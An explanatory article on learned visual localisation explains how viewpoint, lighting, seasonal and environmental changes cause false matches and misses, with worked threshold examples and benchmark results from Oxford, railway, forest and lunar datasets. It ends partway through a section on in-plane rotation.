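# How viewpoint, lighting and environment changes cause errors in learned visual localisation, and how those errors are detected and bounded

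## What does visual localisation compute, and which of its errors are false positives or false negatives?

Visual localisation uses a camera's pictures to work out where the camera is and which way it points. Augmented-reality games use it to pin virtual objects to a real street, and robots use it where satellite positioning is poor, usually because tall buildings block or reflect the signals or because indoor walls absorb them (Schubert, Neubert and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Place Recognition*). Cameras avoid these signal problems, but the software has to recognise a street seen from the pavement at night even though it looks quite different from a car window at noon.

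Learned visual localisation gives some or all of this work to neural networks, programs with a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that are fitted to example images. These networks tend to do well on images that resemble their examples, but their performance on other images is hard to predict. Even when nobody is trying to fool it, the system can accept a wrong answer or miss a right one.

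Visual localisation computes a camera's pose, which is its position (three numbers) and orientation (three angles) in the coordinates of a map. A pose therefore has six degrees of freedom. The image to be localised is called the query image, and a stored image whose location is known is called a reference image.

### Four designs

Image retrieval, which roboticists call place recognition, is the oldest of the four designs in wide use. A network turns each image into a descriptor, a vector of perhaps 128 or 4,096 numbers summarising it. The system compares the query's descriptor with those of all the reference images, often by cosine similarity (the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way). It then selects either the most similar reference image or every one whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The result is that the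 query was taken near a selected image, so its precision is limited by the spacing of the reference images.

Point matching gives a full pose. The network computes descriptors for small patches of the query and pairs them with map points whose 3D positions are known. A geometric solver then searches for the pose that would project those points onto the observed pixels, a problem known as perspective-n-point. Three pairs narrow the pose to at most four candidates, and a fourth normally picks one. Because many pairs are wrong, the solver runs inside RANSAC (random sample consensus), which repeatedly draws three pairs at random, computes a pose, and counts how many of the remaining pairs agree with it to within a few pixels. RANSAC keeps the pose with the most agreement.

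If a share w of the pairs is correct, the number of draws needed to get at least one all-correct triple with probability p is log(1 − p) / log(1 − w³). For p = 99%, this is 35 draws when w = 0.5 and about 4,600 when w = 0.1. A change of light or viewpoint that makes many of the pairs incorrect can therefore cause a solver with a fixed number of draws to fail even when many correct pairs remain.

Matching patches against a whole city is too slow, so the two designs usually work in sequence. Schubert and colleagues describe a pipeline in which retrieval selects a few candidate reference images and the slower patch matching runs only on those. If all the candidates show the wrong street, matching cannot recover the right one.

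In pose regression, a network takes the query image and outputs the pose directly, without a matching step, as PoseNet did in 2015. Schubert and Neubert (2021), in *What makes visual place recognition easy or hard?*, point out that such networks hold the information about the reference images in their weights and infer the pose without comparing any images. Because the network itself serves as the map, the basic version needs new training for each new area.

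Feed-forward 3D models are the newest design. DUSt3R takes two images and predicts a 3D point for every pixel of both, in the first camera's coordinates. The relative pose can be computed from these points. MASt3R adds descriptors for matching pixels between the images. VGGT takes one to hundreds of images and predicts camera poses and depth in one pass. To localise a query in an existing map, one passes it in with reference images whose known poses fix the position and scale of the result.

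### How wrong is a pose?

Two numbers measure the error of a pose. The position error is the straight-line distance in metres between the estimated and the true camera centre. The orientation error is a single angle. If R1 and R2 are the true and the estimated orientation, written as 3 × 3 rotation matrices, the angle is

arccos((trace(R1ᵀR2) − 1) / 2),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The product R1ᵀR2 is the rotation left over after undoing the true one. Every rotation in three dimensions is a turn by some angle θ about some axis, and its matrix has trace 1 + 2cos θ whatever the axis, so the formula simply solves for θ. A perfect estimate leaves the identity matrix, with trace 3 and angle 0. An estimate that is off by a quarter turn leaves trace 1, and the formula gives 90 degrees.

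Position and orientation errors need separate limits because they affect results differently. A position error of half a metre shifts everything by half a metre, but the shift from an orientation error grows with distance. An error of 5 degrees hardly matters for an object at arm's length, but it displaces one 20 metres away by about 1.75 metres. Evaluations therefore tend to count a pose as correct only if it passes both limits, say 0.25 metres and 2 degrees. Evaluators choose these limits, and looser ones reclassify some wrong poses as correct without any change to the system.

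### Wrong answers accepted, right answers missed

Each match or pose usually has a score, which is either the similarity of two descriptors or the number of point pairs that agree with the pose. The system accepts the result if the score is above an acceptance threshold. A false positive is a wrong place match or wrong pose that the system accepts. A false negative is a correct match or usable pose that the system rejects or fails to find. Basic pose regression has no score, so it accepts every pose it produces, even for a photograph of a different city.

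Precision is the share of accepted matches that are correct. Recall is the share of existing matches that the system correctly finds and accepts. The two can differ. Suppose a system receives 100 queries, 80 from places in the map and 20 from places outside it. For each query, it finds the most similar reference image and accepts the match if the similarity is high enough.

| | Accepted, right place | Accepted, wrong place | Rejected | Total |
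|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place is in the map | 54 | 2 | 24 | 80 |
| Place is not in the map | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 54 | 6 | 40 | 100 |

There are 6 false positives, so precision is 54/60, or 90%. Recall is 54/80, or 67.5%. There are 26 false negatives, not 24, because the two known places that the system matched to the wrong image also count as misses. Only the 16 rejections in the second row are correct refusals. According to Schubert and colleagues, evaluations of place recognition seldom count correct refusals, because they vastly outnumber all other outcomes when every query is compared with every reference image.

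Research papers often report a different number, Recall@1, which is the share of queries whose top-ranked reference image is correct. If 68 of the 80 mapped queries have the right image on top, including 14 that the threshold then rejected, Recall@1 is 68/80, or 85%. It doesn't depend on the threshold or on the 20 queries from outside the map, so it would still be 85% with 200 unmapped queries. But a system that always acted on its top-ranked image would make 32 false matches with 20 unmapped queries and 212 with 200. In the second case, its precision would be 24%.

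Recall@1 is computed without giving the system the option to answer "unknown". Schubert and colleagues point out that the measure requires at least one matching reference image per query, so it is undefined for newly visited places, and that working around this by skipping those queries leaves the system's ability to handle them untested. A high Recall@1 is therefore good evidence that a system can find known places, but almost no evidence of what it does elsewhere. The measure suits systems in which a second stage checks the candidates.

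Recall at 100% precision is much stricter. It is the share of correct matches still accepted when the threshold is just high enough to reject every wrong one. If the highest-scoring wrong match in the example scored above all but 32 of the 80 correct ones, the figure would be 32/80, or 40%. Because a single high-scoring wrong match determines the result, the figure can vary considerably between test sets. If a wrong match has the highest score of all, precision never reaches 100% and the figure is undefined, so some evaluations use 99% or 95% precision instead.

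### What "the same place" means

All these counts depend on a list of which image pairs show the same place, and that list depends on how someone chooses to define a place. Schubert and Neubert call place recognition an ill-defined problem. In their example, a picture of the Eiffel Tower and a picture of Notre-Dame can count as showing two places in Paris or one place in France.

Researchers define whether two images show the same place in two main ways. One definition requires the cameras to have stood within a fixed distance of each other, commonly 25 metres, whichever way they pointed. The other requires shared image content, such as the same building in both pictures. Schubert and colleagues use shared content because it lets a later stage compute the camera movement between the two images, which is impossible if they have nothing in common.

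Whether a result counts as an error depends on how "same place" is defined. Suppose two photographs are taken from the same spot, one facing north and one facing south, and show nothing in common. Under the 25-metre distance rule they show the same place, so failing to match them is a false negative. Under the shared-content rule they show different places, so matching them is a false positive. If two cameras 60 metres apart both face the same cathedral front, matching their images is correct under the shared-content rule but a false positive under the distance rule. When a paper reports that a method fails for opposite headings, it is therefore worth checking whether the paper's definition made success possible.

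Even within one rule, the results depend on how far apart two images may be and still count as a match. Schubert and Neubert evaluated two methods on a hand-held recording of a walkway, matching the left side by day against the right side by night. The same method on the same images gave visibly different precision-recall curves under three different distance limits. They also warn that labels based on satellite positions are error-prone and need manual correction, so some recorded errors will be faults in the labels. As a partial remedy, Schubert and colleagues describe a grey zone, where matches between images that overlap only slightly are neither rewarded nor penalised.

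### The two errors do not cost the same

Much of the early work on place recognition served robots that build a map while they move (SLAM, simultaneous localisation and mapping). Such a robot estimates its path one small movement at a time, and the errors add up to drift. In a loop closure, the robot recognises a place it has visited before, links the two visits in its map, and corrects the drift that built up between them.

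A missed loop closure leaves accumulated drift uncorrected, so with 1% drift, a robot that has driven 200 metres is still 2 metres off. A false loop closure can cause a much larger error. In a simplified example, a robot drives 200 metres down a straight corridor in 1-metre steps, and the system wrongly matches the far end to the starting point. The mapping software then computes the layout that minimises the sum of squared disagreements with all the measurements. If it gives the false closure the same weight as each step and works in only one dimension, it shrinks every step to 1/201 of a metre, and the corridor comes out about 1 metre long. Real software gives measurements different weights and works in two or three dimensions, where the corridor would bend as well as shrink, but the error from one false closure would still spread over the whole map.

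This is why recall at 100% precision became the standard measure for loop closure. Schubert and colleagues argue that finding enough correct closures has become more important than avoiding every wrong one, because robust graph optimisation can discount a closure that contradicts the other measurements. Rollo (2026), in *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding*, still compares two loop-closure methods by their maximum recall at 100% precision, though for laser scanners instead of cameras.

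The robust methods also need other measurements that contradict a false match. A mapping robot has hundreds of these, but a robot that has just been switched on and must localise from a single image has none, and it will act on any wrong pose it accepts. Discounting also does not work well when many false closures agree with one another, as can happen in a building with identical floors, where different places look alike to the system (perceptual aliasing).

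### When the images change

A threshold that gives 90% precision on one set of images may not do so on another. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a system receives in use and those it was trained or calibrated on. It can move the scores of both right and wrong matches above or below the threshold. The three forms that matter here are changes in viewpoint, lighting and environment.

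Viewpoint shift means that the camera stands somewhere else, or points or tilts another way. The test collections that Schubert and colleagues list run from nearly pixel-aligned pictures, through opposite sides of a street, to aerial pictures matched against ground-level ones. Appearance shift leaves the scene where it is and changes how it looks, through night, rain, snow or low sun. In environment shift the surroundings themselves are different, either because the network learned on city streets and now works in a forest or because somebody has knocked down the building on the corner. (Schubert and colleagues file roadworks and demolition under appearance. The border is not sharp.)

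A query can also differ from the map without differing from the training data. A network trained on both day and night images may still match a night query poorly to a map recorded during the day. Conversely, a query can closely resemble the reference image even though neither resembles anything in the training data.

Results that Schubert and Neubert reproduce show that the better descriptor can depend on the setting. They compare two older descriptors, NetVLAD and one taken from the network AlexNet, by average precision, which summarises the whole precision-recall curve in a number between 0 and 1. On two drives through Oxford in December 2014, NetVLAD scored 0.87 and the AlexNet descriptor 0.49. On a Norwegian railway line filmed in autumn and again in winter, NetVLAD scored 0.06 and the AlexNet descriptor 0.63. Schubert and Neubert speculate that the train's fixed viewpoint suits the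 AlexNet descriptor, which records where things are in the picture, and that NetVLAD's training images, from Pittsburgh, look more like Oxford than like a railway. The scores themselves are dated, but they show that somebody who had tested only in Oxford would have picked the wrong method for the railway.

### A deployed case: Coco's delivery robots

Niantic Spatial (2026), a spin-off from the maker of the game Pokémon Go, announced in March 2026 that it would supply its Visual Positioning System to Coco Robotics, which runs about 1,000 delivery robots on city pavements. The first version of the system was based on scans of landmarks that the game's players had filmed with their phones. According to Jacobs, in *Pokémon Go's AR data has been turned into centimeter-accurate navigation*, the company trained its models on roughly 30 billion images, which cluster around more than a million popular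 spots and cover many angles, times of day and weather conditions.

Each robot has four cameras at hip height that together cover all directions, whereas players filmed those streets by holding up a phone. From the robot's lower viewpoint, a parked car or a group of pedestrians presumably hides more of a shopfront, and nearby objects look larger relative to distant ones. This viewpoint shift is milder than facing the opposite way, and at least one of the four cameras probably faces what the players filmed. Jacobs reports that Coco considers adapting the existing data straightforward. That may well be true, but the announcement includes no measurements on robot images.

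The accuracy figures also come from the company. Niantic Spatial claims a full six-degree pose "accurate to centimeters", compared with 3 to 5 metres for GPS in good conditions. In places that nobody has scanned beforehand, it claims only three degrees of freedom for its system. The accuracy is given as about 15 centimetres in a company graphic in Science News Explores' *Pokémon Go players helped build new maps of cities*. Niantic Spatial also advertises robust performance in "all conditions" and suggests that competing systems may be unreliable when light and weather vary. The centimetre figures describe how close the good poses are, but not how often the system returns a pose on the wrong corner or no pose at all. Gioino (2026), in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots*, writes that the model can signal when its input is imperfect, which would be a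 way to answer "unknown", but does not report how often the model does so when it should.

The robots' use of the system is also at an early stage. Gioino describes the system as "now being deployed" across the fleet and quotes Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, calling the collaboration "very early". Science News Explores, writing after the system's worldwide release in April, still describes the robots' use of it as yet to come.

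For Coco, a wrong pose that the robot trusts over its other sensors would be worse than no pose. If the system returns no pose, the robot still has the GPS, maps and other sensors it has used so far. Coco's head of product, George O'Brien, told Science News Explores that robots using this equipment sometimes take a wrong turn and have to go back. City pavements are about 1.2 metres wide, so a two-metre error in a trusted pose is enough to put the robot in the road while its map shows it on the pavement.

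## How do new lighting and new surroundings cause misses and false matches?

An acceptance threshold is usually a single number chosen using one set of images. It works as long as correct matches score above it and, for each query, the most similar wrong image scores below it, because that is the image the system would accept by mistake. New lighting and new surroundings can change either group of scores while the threshold stays the same.

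### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. On a city street by day, correct matches score 0.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best wrong image for each query scores 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Both sets of scores are normally distributed. The threshold of 0.68 is 2.4 standard deviations below the correct mean, so the system misses 0.8% of correct matches. It is 2.25 standard deviations above the wrong mean, so 1.2% of the wrong images pass.

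At night the same street looks less like its daytime reference images, and the mean score for correct matches falls to 0.65. This is below the threshold, so the system misses about 73% of correct matches, even though the scores for wrong matches have not changed. If the system instead runs by day in a wood where the bends in the path look much alike, the mean score for correct matches is back at 0.80, but the best wrong images average 0.65, and about 35% of them pass the threshold.

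Retuning the threshold mostly swaps one error for the other:

| Setting | Threshold | Correct matches missed | Wrong images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street by day | 0.68 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Street at night | 0.68 | 73% | 1.2% |
| Street at night, retuned | 0.53 | 0.8% | 35% |
| Wood by day | 0.68 | 0.8% | 35% |
| Wood by day, retuned | 0.83 | 73% | 1.2% |

In both new settings the distance between the two means has halved, from 0.30 to 0.15, and moving the threshold does nothing about that.

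Recall@1 would be a poor indicator of these errors. If the two scores vary independently, the correct image outranks the best wrong one for 99.9% of queries on the street by day, and for about 94% both on the street at night and in the wood. Recall@1 can therefore fall by six points while the system loses nearly three quarters of its accepted matches. The 35% for the wood applies in full to queries from outside the map, which have no correct image to outrank the wrong one. For mapped places, the system would accept a wrong image in at most 6% of cases.

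Real scores overlap in much the same way. Fechner and Neubert (2026), in *VPR-Space*, plotted the similarities of same-place and different-place image pairs, using a recent descriptor, Bag-of-Queries (BoQ). The two groups overlap for day and night drives through Oxford. They overlap even more for noon and night images from a laboratory that imitates the Moon's surface, where no threshold comes close to separating them. The plots include every different-place pair, most of which no system would pick. The highest-scoring wrong image for each query comes from the upper end of the different-place scores, so the overlap in use is worse than the plots suggest.

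Rajani, Milford and Fischer (2026), in *Quantile Transfer for Reliable Operating Point Selection in Visual Place Recognition*, describe the usual practice as tuning a threshold by hand for one environment and then leaving it fixed. They tested how well a threshold carries over within one recording. They set it on the first 10% of the queries, cut the rest into segments of about 1% each, and counted the segments in which every accepted match was correct. On SFU Mountain, a route recorded in dry weather and again at dusk, the average across seven descriptors was 14% of segments, and four of the seven scored zero. MegaLoc, one of the strongest current descriptors, reached 72%. On the Norwegian railway, with summer queries and a winter map, the average was 7%.

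Carrying the threshold over explains only part of this. The rule that set the threshold, which fits a normal curve to the scores without using any known answers, is itself weak. Even when Rajani and colleagues applied it to the later queries' own scores, the success rate averaged 29% on SFU Mountain and 14% on the railway. Carrying the threshold over therefore halved the success rate on those two routes. It made almost no difference on Oxford drives in rain and at dusk, or on street images of Pittsburgh.

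### What light, weather and season do to the matching

Point matching starts with a detector that picks keypoints, small spots with distinctive texture, such as the corner of a window frame. Points can be matched only if the detector picks the same spots in the query as in the map, and new light changes which spots stand out. The shadow of a 3-metre post is about 5 metres long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon and about 11 metres at 15 degrees, so the sharp corner at its tip moves across the pavement during the afternoon. At night, street lamps cast shadows in other directions, lit windows and signs add texture that a daytime map doesn't contain, and unlit walls lose texture. The camera also exposes for longer, so motion smears fine detail. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour moves 28 centimetres during an exposure of 1/30 of a second.

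While building the test set for *Long-Term Visual Localization Revisited*, Toft, Maddern and colleagues (2022) used a phone to take 98 night photographs of Aachen's old town and tried to add them to a 3D model made from daytime images. There were too few matches, and the resulting poses were highly inaccurate, so they marked 10 to 30 corresponding points in each photograph by hand.

Around 2019, one of the best methods on Toft and colleagues' benchmark localised 97.5% of daytime queries and 85.7% of night queries to within 5 metres and 10 degrees. The drop was larger for fine accuracy: 84.8% of daytime poses were within 0.25 metres and 2 degrees, but only 43.9% of night poses were within even a looser limit of 0.5 metres and 2 degrees. Toft and colleagues attribute the drop entirely to the light, since the night photographs were taken from similar viewpoints. There were only 98 night photographs,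 so each one changes the night score by about a percentage point. Newer collections are much larger, such as one from Oxford with 7,179 night queries, described in *ImLoc* (2026).

In the same benchmark, Toft and colleagues gave two methods the right reference images for each night query, so that only the point matching could fail. The method that relied on detected keypoints localised 72.4% of the queries to within 5 metres and 10 degrees, while the one that computed features on a regular grid, without a detector, localised 84.7%. Missing keypoints probably explain part of the gap, but the comparison doesn't show how much, because the grid method also used learned features while the other used hand-designed ones.

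Seasons change the shapes in a scene as well as its colours. Toft and colleagues identify the changing appearance and geometry of vegetation as the main difficulty in their suburban and park images. A map point recorded on a leaf in July has nothing to match in January, and in July the same leaf may hide a wall that a map built in winter relies on. Snow also covers the texture of the ground.

Networks can learn to cope with some of these changes if their training images include them. *RIPE++* (2026), which presents a new keypoint network, reports a trial that replaced 20% of the training data with pairs of day and night images. Localisation on the night photographs of Aachen clearly improved, but daytime localisation got slightly worse, which the paper attributes to having fewer daytime pairs.

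### Light changed on its own, in a simulator

Night images of a real street differ from the map not only in lighting but also in traffic, parked cars and the exact path of the camera. A simulator can change only the lighting. In simulated drives from 2023, a vehicle localised itself on a fixed route at eleven levels of illumination, from level 0, which matched the lighting of the map, to level 10, which was furthest from it. The system first retrieved reference images and then matched keypoints. The table gives the share of estimated poses within 0.25 metres and 2 degrees of the true pose in one of the two simulated towns, with NetVLAD used for retrieval.

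| Keypoint method | Level 0 | Level 6 | Level 8 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint (learned) | 100% | 98% | 87% | 50% |
| R2D2 (learned) | 92% | 77% | 14% | 0.4% |
| D2-Net (learned) | 97% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| SIFT (hand-designed) | 96% | 75% | 13% | 0.4% |

The decline was abrupt for SuperPoint, which stayed above 95% up to level 7 and then lost about half of its poses over the next three levels. R2D2 performed much like SIFT, a method from before deep learning, and D2-Net did worse than both, so learned methods were not necessarily more robust. In the other town, R2D2 still localised 14% at level 10 and SuperPoint 56%, so performance at that level depends on the scene. The learned methods date from 2018 and 2019, though SuperPoint is still in use.

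The ranking was similar when the weather changed. From the best to the worst simulated visibility tested, SuperPoint fell from 98% to 90%, R2D2 from 77% to 31%, and SIFT from 77% to 22%.

The same series also recorded how often navigation failed when the vehicle steered by its estimated poses. With wheel odometry alone, which estimates movement from wheel rotation, navigation failed 9.8% of the time. With D2-Net, the failure rate rose to 20.1% at level 7 and fell to 9.8% at level 10, where the method found no pose within even 5 metres and 10 degrees. With SIFT, it reached 34.4% at level 8 before falling to 21.9%. At middling levels, the system probably still accepted many poses, a good share of them false positives, whereas at the worst levels it found so few that the vehicle relied mostly on wheel odometry. If so, moderately bad lighting can be more dangerous than lighting that spoils every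 match.

### Day, night and season with current descriptors

Whole-image descriptors have improved a great deal since then. In *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?*, Kim, Jung and Kim (2026) tested eleven of them with their published weights. With daytime queries from Oxford and a map recorded at night, MegaLoc's Recall@1 was 98.8% and BoQ's was 99.5%. With summer queries from the Norwegian railway and a winter map, where a match counted as correct within ten frames either way, MegaLoc reached 92.9% and the two best methods reached 96.0%. Judged by Recall@1 alone, matching day images to a night map of the same city route is close to solved.

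However, that test is easier than it looks, because every image in the map has the same lighting. A simplified model shows why. Suppose a descriptor of length 1 is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one set by the place and one by the conditions, with squared lengths p and 1 − p. Suppose too that the parts for different places are perpendicular to each other, as are the parts for different conditions. Two images of the same place in different light then have a cosine similarity of p, two images of different places in the same light have 1 − p, and two images that share neither have 0. If p = 0.4, a daytime query scores 0.4 with the right place at night and 0 with everything else in a night-only map, so the right image ranks first. If the map also contained one daytime image of another street, that image would score 0.6 and rank first instead.

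Kim and colleagues ran this experiment on the real descriptors. For each query, they expanded the map with images of other places taken in the same conditions as the query. None of the added images was taken within 100 metres of the query in Oxford, or within 1,000 frames of it on the railway. The table shows Recall@1 before and after the images were added.

| Descriptor | Oxford, night map | With daytime images added | Railway, winter map | With summer images added |
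|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-CM | 99.3% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 91.1% |
| SelaVPR++ | 99.4% | 99.4% | 96.0% | 80.4% |
| MegaLoc | 98.8% | 98.3% | 92.9% | 79.5% |
| BoQ | 99.5% | 99.4% | 88.5% | 54.4% |
| CosPlace | 91.5% | 60.7% | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| AnyLoc | 95.9% | 20.2% | 22.7% | 3.5% |

AnyLoc and CosPlace do reasonably well in the first column, but once the extra images are added, AnyLoc matches three quarters of the queries to images of the wrong street taken in the same light as the query. The added images barely affect the newer descriptors in Oxford, but on the railway even MegaLoc loses 13 points. In a control, adding night images to the Oxford map had little effect on any method. The larger number of images therefore can't explain the losses by itself, which supports the view that lighting causes them.

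Without the exclusion zone, MegaLoc's Oxford figure would be 79.7% instead of 98.3%. Most of that difference comes from near misses. When an added image ranked first in Oxford, it typically came from about 27 metres away, just beyond the 25 metres that counted as correct. On the railway, such an image was typically 385 frames away, which is an error under any sensible definition.

Maps that mix lighting conditions are common in practice. A fleet of robots may record one district in the morning and the next at night. A daytime query from the night district may then be matched to the morning district because the lighting is more similar. Kim and colleagues also tried to correct this by training simple classifiers to identify the lighting condition from the descriptor alone, then removing the directions in the descriptor that the classifiers used. This improved existing methods on a mixed map,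 but it needs labelled examples of both conditions, so it can't help with lighting that nobody has recorded yet.

Fechner and Neubert's experiments, in a laboratory that simulates the Moon, used the harshest light in recent tests. The camera followed the same fixed path under different lamps, so the viewpoint hardly varied. With one of the two cameras tested, BoQ's average precision was 0.79 between dawn and noon but 0.21 between dawn and night. In one example, the map contains an image taken close to the query, but BoQ's top match is an image from elsewhere with similar lighting. The relative pose computed from that match is wrong by 4 metres and 87 degrees. Kim and colleagues measured the same bias towards similar lighting in Oxford. A plain descriptor from DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network from 2025, was also tested and did not come first on any of the sixteen pairs of recordings.

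These low figures come from a benchmark that had already excluded many of the hardest image pairs. Fechner and Neubert count two images as showing the same place only if pose-estimation software can compute a roughly correct relative pose from them. One pair of laboratory images was taken from the same spot at dawn and at night, but every estimator got the rotation wrong by more than 31 degrees. The benchmark therefore doesn't penalise a method for missing that pair, whereas a distance rule would count the miss as a false negative.

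### How a map ages

Unlike daily changes in light, some changes to a street last, such as a new shop sign or a demolished house. In *Long-term Visual Place Recognition*, Alijani, Peltomäki and colleagues tried to measure how quickly recognition worsens as a place changes. They used drives along one 10-kilometre route through Oxford, spread over 542 days. Because the earliest drives lacked reliable positions, the researchers tested backwards in time, taking their training images and three alternative maps from October and November 2015 and their queries from fifteen drives going back to May 2014.

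Recall@1 started at around 40% and eventually fell below 20%. Linear fits for the three maps show drops of 6.7, 6.2 and 3.9 percentage points per 100 days. The map with the slowest decline was recorded in rain and had less room to fall, because its recall averaged 19% while the other two averaged 37%. The day on which a map was recorded affected recall about as much as a year of ageing.

The rate is only a rough description of what happened on these drives. Alijani and colleagues tested one network, GeM, with one side-facing camera. Two of the drives were at night, 330 and 363 days from the training images, and another was in snow at 282 days, so the fitted lines combine the effect of the map's age with the effects of darkness and snow. The four earliest drives gave good results but covered only parts of the route, so they aren't comparable with the rest. Training also had a large effect.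 With the first map, the network averaged 7% before it had seen any images of the route and 37% after training on a single drive.

The day and night drives behind the near-perfect Oxford scores of 2026 are only four weeks apart, so those scores don't show how fast a map goes out of date today. The most extreme test of ageing in Kim and colleagues' set matches modern photographs of Amsterdam to historical ones. MegaLoc did best on that test, with a Recall@1 of 68.7%, where only one image per query counts as correct.

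### In the forest

New surroundings can cause errors even when the light is good and the map is recent, because the scene may consist of things that were rare in the network's training data or that all look alike. Matheson, McShanag and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Appearance*, studied both problems in two Australian eucalypt forests, Venman and Karawatha, using repeated recordings from the WildCross benchmark. In each forest, the first recording served as the map. The queries came from one recording that followed an extended route and another made about 14 months later. A third ran mostly in the opposite direction, and every descriptor did poorly on it. They sampled about 300 images per recording and counted a match as correct if it was within 25 metres.

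MegaLoc was the best of three descriptors, and its results were as follows.

| Queries | Recall@1 | Recall at 100% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Venman, extended route | 70.4% | 30.5% |
| Venman, 14 months later | 87.5% | 50.9% |
| Venman, mean | 79.0% | 40.7% |
| Karawatha, extended route | 46.6% | 4.5% |
| Karawatha, 14 months later | 72.9% | 10.2% |
| Karawatha, mean | 59.7% | 7.3% |

In Karawatha, MegaLoc found the right place for six in ten queries, but with the threshold high enough to reject every wrong match, it could accept a match for only one in fourteen. Which recordings are hardest also depends on the measure. Karawatha after 14 months has a slightly better Recall@1 than Venman's extended route, but only a third of its recall at 100% precision. The correct match in Karawatha still usually scores highest for its own query, but some wrong matches elsewhere on the route score higher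 than most of the correct ones.

In both forests, a 14-month gap harmed localisation less than the extended route did. This may be because 14 months later it is nearly the same season, so the result doesn't show that forests change slowly.

Matheson and colleagues then examined the 34 of 271 queries from the later Venman recording for which MegaLoc ranked a wrong image first. They attribute most of these failures to self-similarity, where the path between trunks is framed the same way at many points, so a wrong image scores highest. In the others, glare or a change of viewpoint had lowered the right image's score. Both effects appear in the worked example. They don't count the failures of each kind.

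The paper's attempt to repair these failures gives a rough idea, though. A second model reordered the top candidates for queries that looked doubtful, choosing from at most ten images whose similarity was within about 0.025 of the highest. The check for doubtful queries caught 30 of the 34 failures, and for 15 of those the right image was among the candidates. For the other 15, its similarity was too low. Widening the list to the ten highest-scoring images brought in about six more, leaving roughly nine queries for which the right image wasn't in the top ten. So about half of the failures were near-ties that better checking might resolve, and for about a quarter, reordering the top ten could not have helped.

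The reordering helped only a little. The best vision-language model fixed 10 errors and introduced 3, too small a difference to rule out chance, and it lowered recall at 100% precision from 50.9% to 39.9%. Written captions did far worse. Matheson and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol describe every image and searched by text, and the best Recall@1 was 22.1%. By three common measures of text similarity, captions of the same place were at most 9% more alike than captions of different places. Captions may leave out the small differences that distinguish one stretch of path from another. Comparing the positions of tree trunks on the ground, which ignores light and colour, reached 15.1%, compared with 4% for guessing.

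Using the order of the images did help. If query 50 matches map image 80, the queries just before it should match the map images just before 80. When the resemblance is due to chance, the neighbouring images usually don't match. Averaging the similarity scores along such runs of five images raised recall at 100% precision from 50.9% to 71.6% in Venman after 14 months, and from 10.2% to 62.4% in Karawatha.

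Averaging the descriptors themselves over five images raised Recall@1 in Venman from 87.5% to 91.5% but lowered recall at 100% precision from 50.9% to 36.5%. Matheson and colleagues explain that averaging pulls neighbouring descriptors towards a common mean, so places that already looked similar become even more similar. The right image may still rank first, but by a narrower margin, and a single threshold for all queries depends on that margin.

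The forest may be hard because the descriptors come mostly from city images, or because one part of a forest looks much like another. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, AnyLoc should have an advantage, since it uses general-purpose image features with no further training on streets and was designed for unstructured places. It came last, with a Recall@1 of 41.7% in Venman and 27.6% in Karawatha, well behind CosPlace, which was trained on city images. This is evidence against city training as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive, because AnyLoc's features weren't trained for place recognition and it also did poorly on the railway. A fairer test would train the same network once on streets and once on forests, but Matheson and colleagues note that large collections of forest images are scarce.

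Fechner and Neubert assembled sixteen pairs of recordings from Moroccan desert, the slopes of Etna, a simulated lunar landscape and the Moon laboratory. BoQ and MegaLoc, whose final training used mostly city images, performed best on average, each with an average precision of 0.47. They reached about 0.7 on one pair of desert recordings, so city training carries over to some extent. But the best average recall at 100% precision was 8%, and each method's recall at that precision was practically zero on its worst pair. In open terrain, a distant horizon looks the same throughout a long straight drive, and one query's top match showed the same horizon but was taken far from the query's location.

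Bare ground can also leave a system with too little texture. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity crashed in January 2024 after flying over smooth sand. According to Fechner and Neubert, a likely cause was that its navigation system couldn't find enough features on the surface. Ingenuity was tracking its own movement without a map, but matching points against a map needs the same kind of texture.

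## Why does rotating the image break learned matching?

Ingenuity's navigation camera pointed straight down. When an aircraft with such a camera turns to face another way, the same ground stays in view but its picture turns. Something similar happens when somebody turns a phone from portrait to landscape. This is in-plane rotation, a rotation of the camera about its viewing axis. (Turning a forward-facing camera to a new heading is a different problem, because other things come into view.)

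In-plane rotation hides almost none of the scene and doesn't change the lighting, yet it can make learned matching fail almost completely. *Steerers* (Bökman, Edstedt and colleagues, 2023) tested DeDoDe, a learned keypoint detector and descriptor, on 1,500 pairs of photographs from MegaDepth, a collection of outdoor landmarks. The measure, AUC@5°, gives each pair 1 for a perfect relative pose, 0 for an error of 5 degrees or more, and a proportional score in between, and averages the scores. DeDoDe scored 49% on the upright pairs. The researchers then turned the second image of each pair, cycling through 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees from one pair to the next, and the score fell to 12%. A quarter of the pairs still had both images upright, and a quarter of 49% is 12.25%, so the score is about what we would expect if every turned pair had failed.

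### Shifts and turns

A layer of a convolutional network slides a filter, which is a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position p it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products:

response(p) = Σ image(y) · filter(y − p), summed over all pixels y.

If the image shifts by t, pixel y holds the value that was at y − t. Replacing y by y + t turns the sum into Σ image(y) · filter(y − (p − t)), which is the old response at p − t. The response moves with the image, so f(shifted image) = shifted f(image), apart from effects at the borders.

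*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) shows that the same substitution fails for a rotation. Applying a filter to a turned image gives the same result as turning the filter the opposite way, applying it to the original image, and then turning the response. The unturned filter would generally give that result only if it looked the same after the turn. For example, a filter with two weights side by side, −1 and +1, responds where the image gets brighter from left to right. On the left edge of a white wall, it gives a vertical line of strong responses. After a quarter turn the edge is horizontal, so both weights fall on equally bright pixels and the response is zero everywhere.

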